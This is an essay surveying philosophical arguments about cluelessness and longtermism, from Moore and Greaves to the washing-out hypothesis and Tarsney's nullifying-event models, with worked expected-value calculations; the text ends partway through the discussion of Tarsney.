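# Cluelessness and the Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism

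## Unforeseeable consequences, from Moore to Greaves (1903–2016)

Longtermism is the view that, in most of the most important choices people face, what they ought to do depends mainly on how their actions might affect the far future. The epistemic challenge is the objection that nobody can predict these effects well enough to base a choice on them. The worry behind this objection is older than longtermism. For more than a century, philosophers have asked whether unforeseen consequences might outweigh foreseen ones, and in recent decades they have called the resulting predicament "cluelessness".

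The debate often uses two technical terms, credence and expected value. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks rain exactly as likely as no rain has a credence of 0.5 in rain. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. An action with a 10% chance of saving a hundred lives, and no other effects, has an expected value of ten lives.

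### Ripples on a pond

Moore (1903) observed in chapter 5 of *Principia Ethica* that a choice may leave the universe different for all time, and that any permanent difference bears on whether the choice was right. Yet nobody's forecasts reach beyond a few centuries, and most people think they have acted rationally if they have secured a balance of good over some years or even days. They are right only if later effects will not generally reverse that balance. Moore thought this was a large assumption, and that without justifying it we cannot claim any reason at all to act one way rather than another.

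Moore tentatively suggested that, as time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that would have been the same whatever the agent did. The action's effects become trifling changes spread over a wide area, whereas most things of great importance are prominent and concentrated. In most cases, he thought, it will be "all the same a hundred years hence". He did not claim to have proved this, and he conceded that without a proof there is "no rational ground" for calling one action even probably right and another wrong.

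Seventy years later, in *Utilitarianism for and against*, the Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1973) introduced the lasting image of remote consequences as the furthest ripples on a pond after a stone has fallen in. He was defending utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that does most for total happiness, and he assumed that the effects of most acts fade as ripples do. He allowed an exception for Adam and Eve. If they decide to have a child, the difference they make is the whole of later human history, which does not shrink with time. They can judge that choice without the ripple assumption, provided they have some reason to think that each generation will be more happy than not. Ordinary parents differ because ecological forces will limit the future population and other people's descendants would fill the places of theirs. Smart extended the exception to anyone "in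 a position to end human life altogether", which covers many of the choices that interest longtermists most. In other cases he relied on the postulate that effects fade, though he admitted that he did not know how to prove it.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), which shaped most later discussion, Hilary Greaves argues that the unforeseeable effects of an act do not fade over time. If she stops on her way home to help an old lady across the road, both of them reach every later point of their journeys at a different time. They delay some strangers and speed others along, and those strangers do the same to more people. Some of these people were going to conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds is overwhelmingly likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, and everything that child goes on to do is a consequence of helping the lady. Much of what a person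 does in a lifetime matters more than helping someone across a road, and the number of people whose existence depends on the original act grows with each generation.

The British philosopher James Lenman had made the same point in 2000 with a darker story, which Derek Shiller quotes in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. In 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit named Richard spares a pregnant villager, Angie, on a whim. Angie turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. This is less of a coincidence than it sounds, because the number of places in a family tree doubles with each generation back. Hitler's has on the order of 2<sup>100</sup> places in Angie's generation, far more than the number of people then alive. Most people of that time who have any twentieth-century descendants have Hitler among them.

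Shiller nonetheless thinks that Moore was right, for a reason Moore did not give. Greaves and Lenman both work with a deterministic world, in which each act leads to exactly one future. If the laws of nature include genuine chance, an act leaves open an enormous number of futures. When a deck is shuffled fairly, the probability of drawing any given card is the same whether the three of diamonds started at the top or the bottom. Similarly, after two thousand years of chance events, someone like Hitler might have been about as likely to appear whether or not Richard spared Angie. This argument is much better than Moore's, but it requires chance events to be common, which physics has not settled. It also requires the futures that an act leaves open to resemble a random sample of all the futures open before, which may not be true of an act that pushes steadily in one direction.

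### Why large effects do not cancel

Another defence is that although remote effects stay large, the good and bad ones cancel. Greaves answers with the theory of random walks. Suppose each remote effect is a step that adds or subtracts one unit of value, with equal probability and independently of the rest, and let S<sub>n</sub> be the sum after n steps. The expected value of S<sub>n</sub> is zero, which makes the cancellation idea tempting, but its expected distance from zero grows with the square root of n. For large n this distance is about √(2n/π), or roughly 80 units after 10,000 steps.

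Now suppose the foreseeable benefit of helping the old lady is worth one unit. After 10,000 unforeseen steps, the total is positive about 50.4% of the time and negative about 49.6%. Real effects vary in size and are often correlated, but positive correlation tends to make their sum larger in either direction. Greaves accepts that nobody is ever justified in a credence much above 50% that one act will in fact turn out better than another.

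She does not think this matters much, because an act can be better in two ways. It is objectively better than an alternative if its consequences are in fact better, and subjectively better if it has the higher expected value given the agent's credences at the time of choice. In the random walk, the unforeseen steps have a typical size of 80 units but an expected value of zero, so helping the lady is still worth one unit in expectation.

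The general argument works by pairing possibilities. Take two acts, A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub>, and two remote outcomes, E<sub>1</sub> and E<sub>2</sub>. Perhaps A<sub>1</sub> would lead to E<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>2</sub> to E<sub>2</sub>; perhaps it is the other way round. If the agent gives both hypotheses the same credence p, then together they contribute

p[V(E<sub>1</sub>) − V(E<sub>2</sub>)] + p[V(E<sub>2</sub>) − V(E<sub>1</sub>)] = 0

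to the difference in expected value between the acts, where V stands for value. Do this for every unforeseeable effect and only the foreseeable ones remain. Greaves uses "foreseeable" generously. It covers any effect whose probability the choice alters in a definite way, even if the effect stays very unlikely, so a small reduction in the risk of human extinction would count.

Norcross (1990), in *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future*, had reached much the same view. In his example, a dictator lets a visitor decide whether a prisoner named Smith lives or dies. A second prisoner, Jones, shares Smith's fate if a coin lands heads and gets the opposite if it lands tails, and the visitor never learns the result. Sparing Smith saves one and a half lives in expectation, and condemning him saves half a life. With a third prisoner, Wilson, who has a coin of his own, the figures are two and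 one. Both coins land tails one time in four, and in that case sparing Smith saves one man, while condemning him would have saved two. The visitor should plainly still spare Smith, and Norcross thinks the choice is just as clear with seven million other prisoners. The difference in expectation is always one life, and a life is worth no less when other lives are also at stake.

### Lenman and the principle of indifference

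The visitor in Norcross's example knows that a coin toss decides the outcome, but no coin toss determines which acts of kindness lead to dictators. Lenman's objection concerns this difference.

Lenman's larger target was consequentialism, the view that the moral status of an act depends entirely on its consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out his argument. Many of the most significant acts change who will exist, and such changes have massive and inscrutable effects. If right acts are those with the best actual consequences, it is almost impossible to know whether anyone acts rightly, including Hitler when he started the Holocaust. But Hitler obviously acted wrongly, so consequentialism is false. Greaves thinks the problem extends well beyond consequentialism, since any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

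Lenman argues that moving to expected value does not help, because the pairing argument presupposes a principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities the evidence does not distinguish should get equal credence. Without some such rule, a person could have a credence of 0.9 that helping the old lady would lead to a dictator and leaving her would not, in which case the pairs would not cancel. There would be no grounds for objecting, even if the person admitted to having no reason for that credence.

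Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each cover is a single colour. The cover is either red or not red, and you have no evidence either way, so your credence in red should be 1/2. But the cover is also either red, green, blue, yellow or some other colour, so by the same reasoning your credence should be 1/5. This is called the problem of multiple partitions, where a partition is a way of dividing up the possibilities. The principle could be restricted to natural divisions, which would arguably exclude both of these, but that restriction is harder to defend for continuous quantities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. If you spread your credence evenly over the possible lengths, the probability of a side under 1 centimetre is 1/2. If you spread it evenly over the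 possible volumes, the probability is 1/8, and length and volume seem equally natural. Many philosophers have concluded that no principle of this kind is true.

Greaves replies that critics of the principle of indifference reject too much. The paradoxes refute the unrestricted principle, but that alone proves little, because almost any true principle is a special case of some false generalisation. She argues that some restricted version must be right, since people rely on one all the time. Someone told only that a coin is about to be tossed should have a credence of 1/2 in heads. Researchers interpreting a medical trial typically start from a "flat" prior, which is an indifference assumption. A person who rejected all such assumptions would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice.

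Greaves argues that the principle of indifference applies to the case of the old lady. For any causal story in which helping her produces a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible counterpart in which leaving her at the kerb produces him, and it would be bizarre to believe one more than the other. Greaves uses "simple cluelessness" for ignorance of remote effects where every story favouring one act has an equally plausible counterpart favouring the other. She grants that nobody has yet formulated the right restriction on the principle, so her case rests on the intuition that it clearly applies here. Elinor Mason had been less hopeful about defending the principle. Her *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) argues that it has no independent justification, but that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality altogether,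 consequentialist or not.

Lenman had a further argument, which an appeal to indifference does not answer. He asked why a consequentialist should care about expected value. If the reason is that people who maximise it bring about better results, it relies on facts about actual consequences that nobody knows. The MIT notes suggest that there may be independent grounds for judging acts by what the agent could expect, for instance that this fits the subject of morality better. That seems right for judging conduct. Much of the later debate about longtermism takes some such answer for granted and is about what the expected values are.

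### Complex cluelessness and the malaria nets

The defence of indifference depends on symmetry, and Greaves's most influential point is that many important choices lack it. She calls these cases of complex cluelessness. Three conditions define them:

1. The agent has some reason to expect the unforeseeable effects of one act to be better by a substantial margin, as a systematic tendency.
2. The agent also has some reason to expect this of the other act.
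3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with the money and time they give. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes insecticide-treated bednets, and when Greaves wrote, charity evaluators consistently ranked it among the most cost-effective charities. The standard calculation counted only deaths averted among children under five. In slides for a talk on the same argument, Greaves put the cost at $3,000 per life saved, or about $50 per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health), which implies about 60 such years for each child saved.

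The calculation leaves out the effects on everyone else. A child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years, and will probably have children too. Lower child mortality also affects how many children other parents have, though the size of this effect is hard to estimate. Greaves assumes for the sake of argument that the net result is a larger population. Whether that is good depends on whether the world has too many people or too few, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides. Aid may also have political effects. Emily Clough, writing in *Boston Review* in 2015, worried that when outsiders pay for front-line health services, governments in poor countries do less to provide them and citizens do less to demand them. According to the slides, saving lives may also change levels of wealth, and through wealth the risk of human extinction. Greaves thinks the knock-on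 effects together almost certainly exceed 60 life years in one direction or the other, but she doesn't think anyone knows which.

A small change in credences can upset the ranking. Suppose, for illustration, that nets directly add 60 life years by saving a child, and that the knock-on effects of saving the child will either add or subtract 600. With a credence of 0.5 in each outcome, the expected knock-on effects are zero and the nets are worth 60 life years. With a credence of 0.45 in the good outcome and 0.55 in the bad one, the expected knock-on effects are minus 60 life years, cancelling the direct benefit. Few people could defend 0.5 over 0.45 on a question like overpopulation.

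Greaves argues that the principle of indifference cannot supply the 0.5. Moving your hand to the left might set off a distant hurricane, but so might keeping it still, and the two possibilities are symmetrical. The arguments over whether the world is overpopulated lack this symmetry, because each side relies on different evidence and values. No plausible rule demands equal credence in a claim and its negation whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

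Greaves is much less sure what follows. She allows that a sceptic may be right to say that a rational person just settles on some credences and acts on them, but she also explores the idea that such agents should have imprecise credences. She notes that some would-be donors give nothing, or less than they might, because they fear doing harm. But she points out that choosing a career, having children and going to war all meet the three conditions, and that most people do not find everyday decisions of this kind paralysing. Perhaps the donors are too anxious, or the three conditions miss the source of their anxiety.

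### Does the distinction survive?

Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, using the example of helping an old lady across the road. Old ladies may tell their grandchildren about the kind things strangers do, and children who hear such stories may grow up more charitable and more inclined to join the effective altruism movement. Helping her would then systematically lead to more donations of the sort that left Greaves clueless. Yim adds that most acts that affect other people probably have some systematic influence on them, and that the resulting chain of effects is likely to include a complex link.

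Greaves's own test supports Yim here. The story about the grandchildren has no exact counterpart, because it is clearly less plausible that the old lady would go home and inspire her grandchildren with tales of kindness if you had walked past her. The two credences differ, so the two possibilities do not cancel out. The distinction between simple and complex cluelessness works poorly as a way to divide acts into two kinds, since even Greaves's main example of simple cluelessness has a complex part.

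It works better as a distinction between effects. The crossing still alters the traffic and the timing of conceptions, and the appeal to exact counterparts works as well as before for those effects. Yim's argument therefore does not revive Lenman's worry about dictators. It does leave some faint systematic tendencies, which may or may not be big enough to matter.

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, offers a way to set most of them aside. He agrees that exact equality is too much to ask, since helping the lady surely changes the probability that you will have befriended her five years from now. He proposes to call cluelessness simple whenever there is no reason to expect the unforeseeable effects of one act to be substantially better than those of the other. He also ties the distinction to how sensitive the causal links are. Simple cluelessness typically involves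 sensitive links, which small changes in the background would break, as with the chain from a delayed pedestrian to a particular child. An insensitive link, such as that between a switch and a lamp, would survive such changes. Yim's story involves both kinds. Whether one particular grandchild joins a movement depends on many accidents, but a general tendency for kindness to spread, if there is one, would be fairly insensitive to them.

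The argument now depends heavily on the word "substantially", and for a longtermist, a faint tendency does not obviously have a small expected effect. A one-in-a-billion change in the probability of something that affects a trillion lives is worth a thousand lives in expectation, far more than a safe crossing. Anyone who wants to ignore such tendencies has to argue that an act's expected effects shrink with time, which applies Moore's suggestion to expected value.

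## The washing-out hypothesis (2021 onwards)

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) discuss the washing-out hypothesis, the claim that the expected differences between actions shrink so quickly over time that near-term effects dominate expected value. If this held for every important choice, longtermism would be false no matter how long humanity lasted.

The washing-out hypothesis is about expected effects. Greaves and MacAskill think it is false of actual effects, which Greaves had already argued do not fade, but much more plausible of expected ones. They accept that expected effects wash out in some decisions, but deny that this happens when a society decides how to spend its money. To show this, they need only one available option whose expected benefits after the first hundred years or so are much larger than the greatest expected benefits the money could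 achieve before then.

### Persistent states

Their candidates all involve persistent states. Each condition the world could be in at a single moment can be treated as a point in a space, and history as a path through that space. A persistent state is a region that the world, once inside, can be expected to stay in for an extremely long time. If the world may soon settle into either of two such regions, one much better than the other, and something we do now changes the odds, the difference we make will last about as long as the world stays in the region it enters. For example, we can know that there will be no people in the year 10,000 if humanity dies out first, without foreseeing what people would otherwise be doing then.

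Extinction is the obvious example of a persistent state, since humans would be very unlikely to evolve again. The survival of humanity also counts, even though longtermists take the risk of extinction seriously, because the definition uses expected duration. With a 50% chance of extinction this century and a 50% chance of lasting another million years, the expected duration is still about half a million years. Greaves and MacAskill also give an example that does not require extinction, in which an artificial superintelligence, perhaps one installed by a dictator, takes control of civilisation for as long as it lasts.

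Whether such options beat malaria nets is partly a matter of arithmetic, and their best-evidenced calculation concerns asteroids. NASA began the Spaceguard Survey in 1996 to find objects that might hit the Earth. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and had tracked more than 90% of nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide, along with almost all of those over ten kilometres. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the impact of a ten-kilometre asteroid would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would let people cut that chance by a twentieth. They conclude that the survey reduced the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10<sup>−16</sup> for every $100 spent. (Working backwards, this implies a chance of roughly one in 1.4 million that such an asteroid would hit in the period they consider.)

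The rest is multiplication. If 10<sup>24</sup> people are expected to live in the future, each $100 saves

5 × 10<sup>−16</sup> × 10<sup>24</sup> = 5 × 10<sup>8</sup>

lives in expectation, or 500 million. With 10<sup>18</sup> future people the figure is 500, and with 10<sup>14</sup> it is 0.05. Nets save a life for around $4,000, which is 0.025 lives per $100, so the survey beats them as long as the expected future population is above 5 × 10<sup>13</sup>.

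The smallest of the three population estimates assumes ten billion people per century for a million years, all of them on Earth. The middle one could come from a one-in-a-billion credence that humanity will fill the solar system. The largest depends on small credences in much bigger futures, such as settlement of the galaxy or conscious digital minds, though Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least this high. They repeat the calculation for other kinds of spending, with these results in expected lives per $100:

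| Spending | 10<sup>24</sup> future people | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey, to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making superintelligence safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

All these figures come from the June 2021 working paper. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) later included the paper as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*.

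The right-hand column is much less encouraging than the others. The survey beats nets by a factor of two, but that money is already spent. Finding the remaining asteroids would do about a thousand times less good than nets, and pandemic prevention would do slightly less. Only the last row comfortably beats nets, and it has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for it, and they rely on their own judgement that $1 billion, carefully spent, would avert at least 1% of possible catastrophes. Persistent states can therefore keep expected effects from washing out, but where the probabilities are easiest to defend, the case for further spending depends on a future much larger than a million years on Earth.

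### Estimates that get noisier

*Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"* (Webb, 2021) offers a simple mathematical account of how washing out could happen for most good causes, which do not work by moving the world into a lasting state.

An altruist estimates the benefit of a project for each future year t. The estimate, s(t), is the true benefit plus a random error. Before seeing any evidence, the altruist expects the benefit to be zero, with variance σ<sup>2</sup> (a measure of how far the true benefit might lie from zero). The error has a variance of its own, f(t), which grows as t increases. If both follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curves, then Bayes' rule for updating on evidence gives

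expected benefit in year t = s(t) / (1 + f(t)/σ<sup>2</sup>).

When the error is small, the expected benefit is close to the altruist's estimate. It is half the estimate when f(t) equals σ<sup>2</sup>, and it falls towards zero as the error keeps growing. The altruist therefore discounts future benefits because of the error in estimating them, while caring just as much about future people.

In Webb's illustration, one project appears to yield 100 healthy life years annually for 70 years. Another appears to yield nothing for two centuries and then 50 a year until year 1,000. At face value, the second is better, by 40,000 to 7,000. If the variance of the error grows linearly with time and estimates have lost half their weight by year 100, the second project is still better, by about 6,500 to 5,300. If they have instead lost half by year 10, the first is better, by about 2,100 to 800.

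For a benefit that seems to last forever, whether the expected total is finite depends on how fast f(t) grows. If f(t) grows in proportion to t<sup>β</sup>, the total is infinite when β is 1 or less, but finite when β is greater than 1, in which case a near-term project may have a higher expected total.

David Bernard tried to measure this growth in Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*. He used eight randomised trials of development programmes, including cash transfers in Colombia, deworming in Kenya and psychotherapy in Pakistan. The trials followed people for 5 to 20 years. Bernard used a statistical method to predict the later results from the early ones, drawing on other data about how the two are related, and compared the predictions with what happened. He compared predictions of the same result made at different distances in time, because long-range questions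 might happen to be easier or harder than short-range ones. For instance, one can predict the effect of deworming on income after ten years from two years of data or from six.

The mean squared error, in standardised units, grew by 0.0009 a year, with a standard error of 0.0011, so the data are consistent with no growth. Bernard nonetheless extended the linear trend into the far future. With a prior variance of 0.054, an estimate then keeps 10% of its weight after 561 years and 1% after 6,168. (Rethink Priorities' summary of the work gives 1,600 and 18,000 years, which do not fit these parameters.) If β, the exponent on time, is 3/2 instead of 1, the weight falls to 10% after 68 years. If β is 2/3, this takes 13,276 years.

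The straight-line version is fairly favourable to longtermism, even though these numbers look bad for it. A project that seems to yield one unit of value a year for a million years has an expected total of about 600 units, of which only about 60 arrive in the first century. That total is less than 0.1% of the project's apparent value, but nine-tenths of it lies in the far future. Twenty years of data cannot distinguish this case from one in which β is 3/2. The total is then about 38 units, of which about 26 arrive in the first century, so near-term effects dominate.

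The results also depend on keeping σ<sup>2</sup> fixed. Perhaps actions can make a much bigger difference in a thousand years than next year, in which case σ<sup>2</sup> should grow as well. If it grows as fast as the error does, distant estimates lose no more weight than near ones.

Neither Webb's model nor Bernard's version of it suits persistent states. In both models, forecasts keep getting worse over time, whereas most of the uncertainty about a persistent state comes at the start. It is hard to predict whether humanity will survive the next few centuries, but if it does not, we can easily predict that the human population in the year 5000 will be zero. A single bell curve centred on zero also poorly represents a choice between two lasting outcomes that are far apart. Bernard replies that one can still treat a lower risk of extinction as a stream of expected value over time. That is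 true, but trials of cash transfers provide little evidence about how noisy estimates of that stream would be.

### How many decisions?

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad is willing to grant that longtermism was true of the decision to fund the Spaceguard Survey. But he thinks such cases, where the best option's expected long-term benefits are larger than the expected short-term effects of any alternative, are unusual.

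One reason is that large lasting effects may be so improbable that they add little to expected value. If an act's long-term effects followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of saving more than fifty would be under one in a million. Thorstad supports this with work by economic historians on which events leave lasting traces. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant differences between the most and least bombed areas in population, poverty or consumption. Apparent exceptions, such as the plough's effect on the division of labour between men and women, are few and disputed, and most also had very large short-term effects.

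This is decent evidence about ordinary decisions, but it bears much less on extinction. Bombed cities recovered because people survived to rebuild them.

Good and bad possibilities may also cancel out, which is what Thorstad himself means by "washing out". A driver might crash into the future founder of a world government or into her chief opponent. The Roman sack of Carthage surely changed the modern world, but it is still hard to say whether for better or worse. If we start with no idea whether an act's distant effects are good or bad, weak evidence should not move us far from treating the two as equally likely.

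The evidence about distant effects is usually weak. Thorstad reports that forecasts over 20 or 30 years have a mixed record, and that he knows of no studies of forecasts over centuries outside a few narrow scientific fields. Very few economists or risk analysts attempt forecasts that long. Longtermists also have to predict value itself, which depends on many things at once, as the knock-on effects of malaria nets show.

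Thorstad's last reason is that people are unaware of most of their options. For example, treating seventeen particular children for blindness, each on exactly the right day, might improve the course of history. But a donor with $5,000 has no way of finding those children, and in practice chooses between half a dozen charities. If options with huge long-term benefits are rare, those six probably include none.

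Even the case Thorstad grants is closer than he suggests. He puts the survey's cost at about $7 per future life if 10<sup>13</sup> people are still to come. But he also assumes that asteroids over a kilometre wide strike once in 6,000 centuries, and that each strike has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. With a budget of $70 million, those inputs give about $42,000 per life, even if detection removed the whole risk. The survey would then match the nets only if about 10<sup>14</sup> people were still to come.

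Greaves and MacAskill offer a general reply to such doubts: a society that knows of no good way to help the far future can pay for research to find one, or invest the money until one is found. A critic therefore has to show that nothing useful is available now and that nothing is likely to be found later. How hard this is to show depends on how promising such research is, and Thorstad leaves readers to judge that. There is less disagreement than one might expect about the wider question of scope. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal view that the standard arguments support, which covers a small set of risks and choices, from a more expansive one. They reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

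### A billion years away

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives three arguments that effects a billion or more years from now should have no influence on our decisions.

The first is about infinity. If the universe lasts forever, then raising your hand now disturbs particles that disturb other particles without end. Over infinite time, chance fluctuations will produce new galaxies, and your gesture will cause infinitely many good and bad events in them. The total value of any act is then its ordinary value plus infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Even a 0.1% credence in this cosmology makes the act's expected value undefined.

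This objection proves too much, because it applies to anyone who wants to add up all the consequences of an act, not only to longtermists. In Schwitzgebel's own example, the calculation cannot show whether it is better to give a million dollars to charity or to use it to burn down a neighbour's house. Christian Tarsney and Hayden Wilkinson have proposed a way round the problem, which compares what two acts make probable at each place and time instead of comparing their totals, though Schwitzgebel doubts that it covers every case. Longtermists could also ignore whatever happens after the stars burn out, on the grounds that nobody can know anything about it. Schwitzgebel answers that ignorance might then justify a much earlier cut-off.

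His second argument is that we are clueless about which actions would be good for the world in a billion years. He makes the point by inventing stories that run against the usual longtermist ones. In one of them, a nuclear war now would be good for humanity. Suppose the risk of extinction is 2% per century. The chance of surviving the next 10,000 years, or 100 centuries, is then

0.98<sup>100</sup> ≈ 13.3%.

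Now suppose that a war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but would frighten the survivors into taking more care, so that the risk falls to 1.9% per century. The chance of survival becomes

0.95 × 0.981<sup>100</sup> ≈ 14.0%.

Schwitzgebel does not want a nuclear war. He argues that it is easy to make up a story about the distant future and attach numbers to it, and that we have no good way to tell which stories to believe. The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If the survivors' risk fell only to 1.95%, the odds would be 13.3% with or without the war. But longtermist calculations can be sensitive to their assumptions too. Even asteroid detection might do harm, by encouraging people to develop dangerous technology for moving asteroids.

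It is less clear what should follow. Schwitzgebel sees that credences of 50.1% and 49.9% would not be close enough to equal, because with trillions of lives at stake even that difference would decide the matter. He suggests that perhaps our credence should be exactly 50%. But Greaves's defence of indifference works only for mirror images, and the war story and the case for peace rely on different evidence about how people behave. Schwitzgebel's other suggestion, that expected value is the wrong tool here, fits his argument better.

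The third argument grants that we can tell good distant effects from bad ones, but holds that such effects are too improbable to matter. For a donation today to make a difference in a billion years, its effect has to last that long. Humanity might die out later anyway, or might have survived without the donation. If the effect has a 50% chance of ending each century, the probability that it lasts ten million centuries is less than one in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>.

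Longtermists such as MacAskill and Toby Ord would reject the constant 50% because they think we may be living at an unusually dangerous time. The risk of extinction could later fall and stay low, for instance once people have settled several star systems. Schwitzgebel gives this a 1% chance, provided that humanity survives the next 10,000 years. He assumes that the chain would then have a 1% chance of breaking every million years. Even so, it would have only a 0.004% chance of lasting the full billion years.

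But those assumptions leave much value before the billion-year mark. A 1% risk per million years means an expected duration of 100 million years. At ten billion people per century, that is 10<sup>16</sup> lives, and a 1% chance of it is worth 10<sup>14</sup>, which is Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate. Schwitzgebel could therefore be right about the billion-year future without refuting longtermism, which concerns anything more than about a century away. He supports planning for the next thousand years and thinks much of what longtermists recommend is plausibly good on that scale. His argument does threaten the larger population estimates, at least where they depend on civilisations lasting billions of years. Without those estimates, pandemic prevention does slightly worse than malaria nets, and the search for the remaining asteroids does far worse. The comparison also becomes very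 sensitive to how often later events would undo what we achieve now or make it irrelevant.

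## Tarsney's two models: cubic growth and steady state (2019–2023)

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney builds two models to find out how much such events weaken the case for longtermism. In his example, a foundation can spend $1 million on public health in poor countries or on reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. The best estimate he found is that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000. If each life saved adds 30 healthy life years, the public-health option is worth 10,000 healthy life years. Tarsney treats this as one unit of value and asks whether spending the money on existential risk is worth more.

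Tarsney grants longtermists favourable assumptions about morality and rational choice. He measures value by total welfare, assumes precise credences, and uses the rule of maximising expected value. But on most factual questions, he picks numbers that make longtermism look worse.

We might fail to improve the far future because we lack the power, or because we don't know how to use it. Tarsney finds the first explanation much less plausible. An ordinary person who knew the objective chance of every consequence of every action open to them could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, and include enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade the leaders to follow it. If we can't do anything comparable, the reason is our ignorance. The models would work for either problem, but Tarsney interprets their probabilities as the ones our evidence supports.

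Tarsney concentrates on whether effects last, because other doubts tend to count against both the longtermist option and the public health one. Someone who thinks charities rarely achieve much has reason to be sceptical of both. Doubts about persistence mainly count against the longtermist option, and they can reduce its value by many orders of magnitude. Survival and extinction both have to be persistent states, since preventing extinction gains little if humanity dies out soon afterwards anyway, or if another civilisation would soon have replaced humanity had it gone extinct.

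### Nullifying events

In Tarsney's example, the far future begins 1,000 years from now, which he labels t = 0. From then on, whatever the money achieved lasts until the first "exogenous nullifying event", after which it no longer matters whether the intervention succeeded. Some of these events are catastrophes. If the foundation prevents a deadly pandemic but a war kills everyone in the year 5000, the world is left as empty as the pandemic would have made it. An event can also nullify the intervention by replacing a lost civilisation. If humanity dies out and another intelligent species evolves on Earth, or settlers arrive from elsewhere in the universe, there is a civilisation again, much as if humanity had survived.

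Suppose these events occur at a constant average rate of r per year, whichever option the foundation chooses. The probability that none has occurred by year t is then e<sup>−rt</sup>. With r at 0.001, this probability is about 90% after a century, 37% after a thousand years and 0.005% after ten thousand. Tarsney multiplies the value at stake in each year by this probability, which has the same effect as discounting it exponentially at a rate of r. Welfare in the distant future still counts in full, but the foundation is less likely to affect it.

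### The equations

The cubic growth model assumes that humanity will eventually spread to other stars in all directions at a constant speed. The settled region is a growing sphere, so its volume increases with the cube of time. The expected value of the longtermist option is

p × ∫ [v<sub>e</sub> + v<sub>s</sub> × n(s(t − t<sub>l</sub>))] × e<sup>−rt</sup> dt,

where the integral adds up all the years from t = 0 to t<sub>f</sub>. In the steady state model, humanity never leaves the solar system, so the term for other stars disappears:

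p × v<sub>e</sub> × ∫ e<sup>−rt</sup> dt.

| Symbol | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Increase in the probability that a civilisation exists at t = 0 | 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> |
| v<sub>e</sub> | Value per year on Earth | 600,000 units (6 billion healthy life years) |
| v<sub>s</sub> | Value per year at each settled star | 30,000 units (300 million people) |
| n(x) | Number of stars within x light years of Earth | 2.2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> per cubic light year out to 130,000 light years, 2.9 × 10<sup>−10</sup> beyond |
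| s | Speed of settlement | A tenth of the speed of light |
| t<sub>l</sub> | Start of settlement | 0 |
| t<sub>f</sub> | Date after which nothing more is at stake | 10<sup>14</sup> years (cubic growth), 5 × 10<sup>8</sup> (steady state) |
| r | Nullifying events per year | Left open |

Tarsney admits that his estimate of the speed of settlement is less cautious than most of his other estimates. The model cubes this speed, so halving it would cut the value of settling the galaxy to roughly an eighth.

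He gets p from a calculation about labour. Five billion people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year supply 10<sup>13</sup> hours of work annually, or 10<sup>16</sup> over a thousand years. Tarsney assumes that if humanity devoted all of this to surviving the millennium, it could raise its chances by at least one percentage point. A million dollars pays ten people for a year, which is 20,000 hours. Therefore

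p = 0.01 × (2 × 10<sup>4</sup> / 10<sup>16</sup>) = 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>,

or one chance in 50 trillion. This treats every hour as equally useful, although the first hours spent on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the last. Tarsney thinks the true figure could easily be several orders of magnitude higher. He mentions an estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which implies a p of about 10<sup>−7</sup>, five million times larger.

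### Working through a case in each model

The steady state model needs very little arithmetic. Multiplying p by v<sub>e</sub> gives 1.2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> units a year, and the average wait for a nullifying event is 1/r years, so the longtermist option is worth about

1.2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> / r.

If such an event happens once in a million years on average, the option is worth 0.012 units, or 120 healthy life years, compared with 10,000 from public health. The option breaks even if r falls to about 1.2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, or one event in 83 million years. Even if r were zero, the option would be worth only six units, because Tarsney assumes that the solar system supports civilisation for 500 million more years.

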